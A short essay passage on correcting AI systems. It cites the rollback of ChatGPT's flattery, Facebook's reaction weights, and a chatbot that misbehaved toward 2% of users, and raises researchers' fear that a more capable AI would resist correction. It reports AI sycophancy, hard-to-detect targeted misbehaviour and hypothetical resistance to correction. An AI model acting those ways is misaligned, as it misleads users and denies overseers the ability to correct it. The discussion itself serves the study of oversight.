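OpenAI removed much of ChatGPT's flattery by changing its standing instructions late on a Sunday night. It then took about a day to restore the older model. Facebook could likewise set the weight of an "angry" reaction to zero. Neither system did anything to prevent these changes. Some researchers fear that a more capable AI would resist correction, but they can't learn from either case how likely that is or how to stop it.

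We can learn more from the cases about how people notice that a correction is needed. HH was easy to catch because it flattered everybody, including people who found this ridiculous and said so in public. Williams and colleagues' chatbot misbehaved with only 2% of its users, so it would have been much harder to catch. Problems in a personalised feed are also harder to catch, because each user is the only one who sees what the software has chosen for them.

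Vendrov and Nixon themselves worried that success in making recommenders well-behaved might lead people to trust them and hand over more decisions to AI, and that the same methods might stop working on more capable systems.
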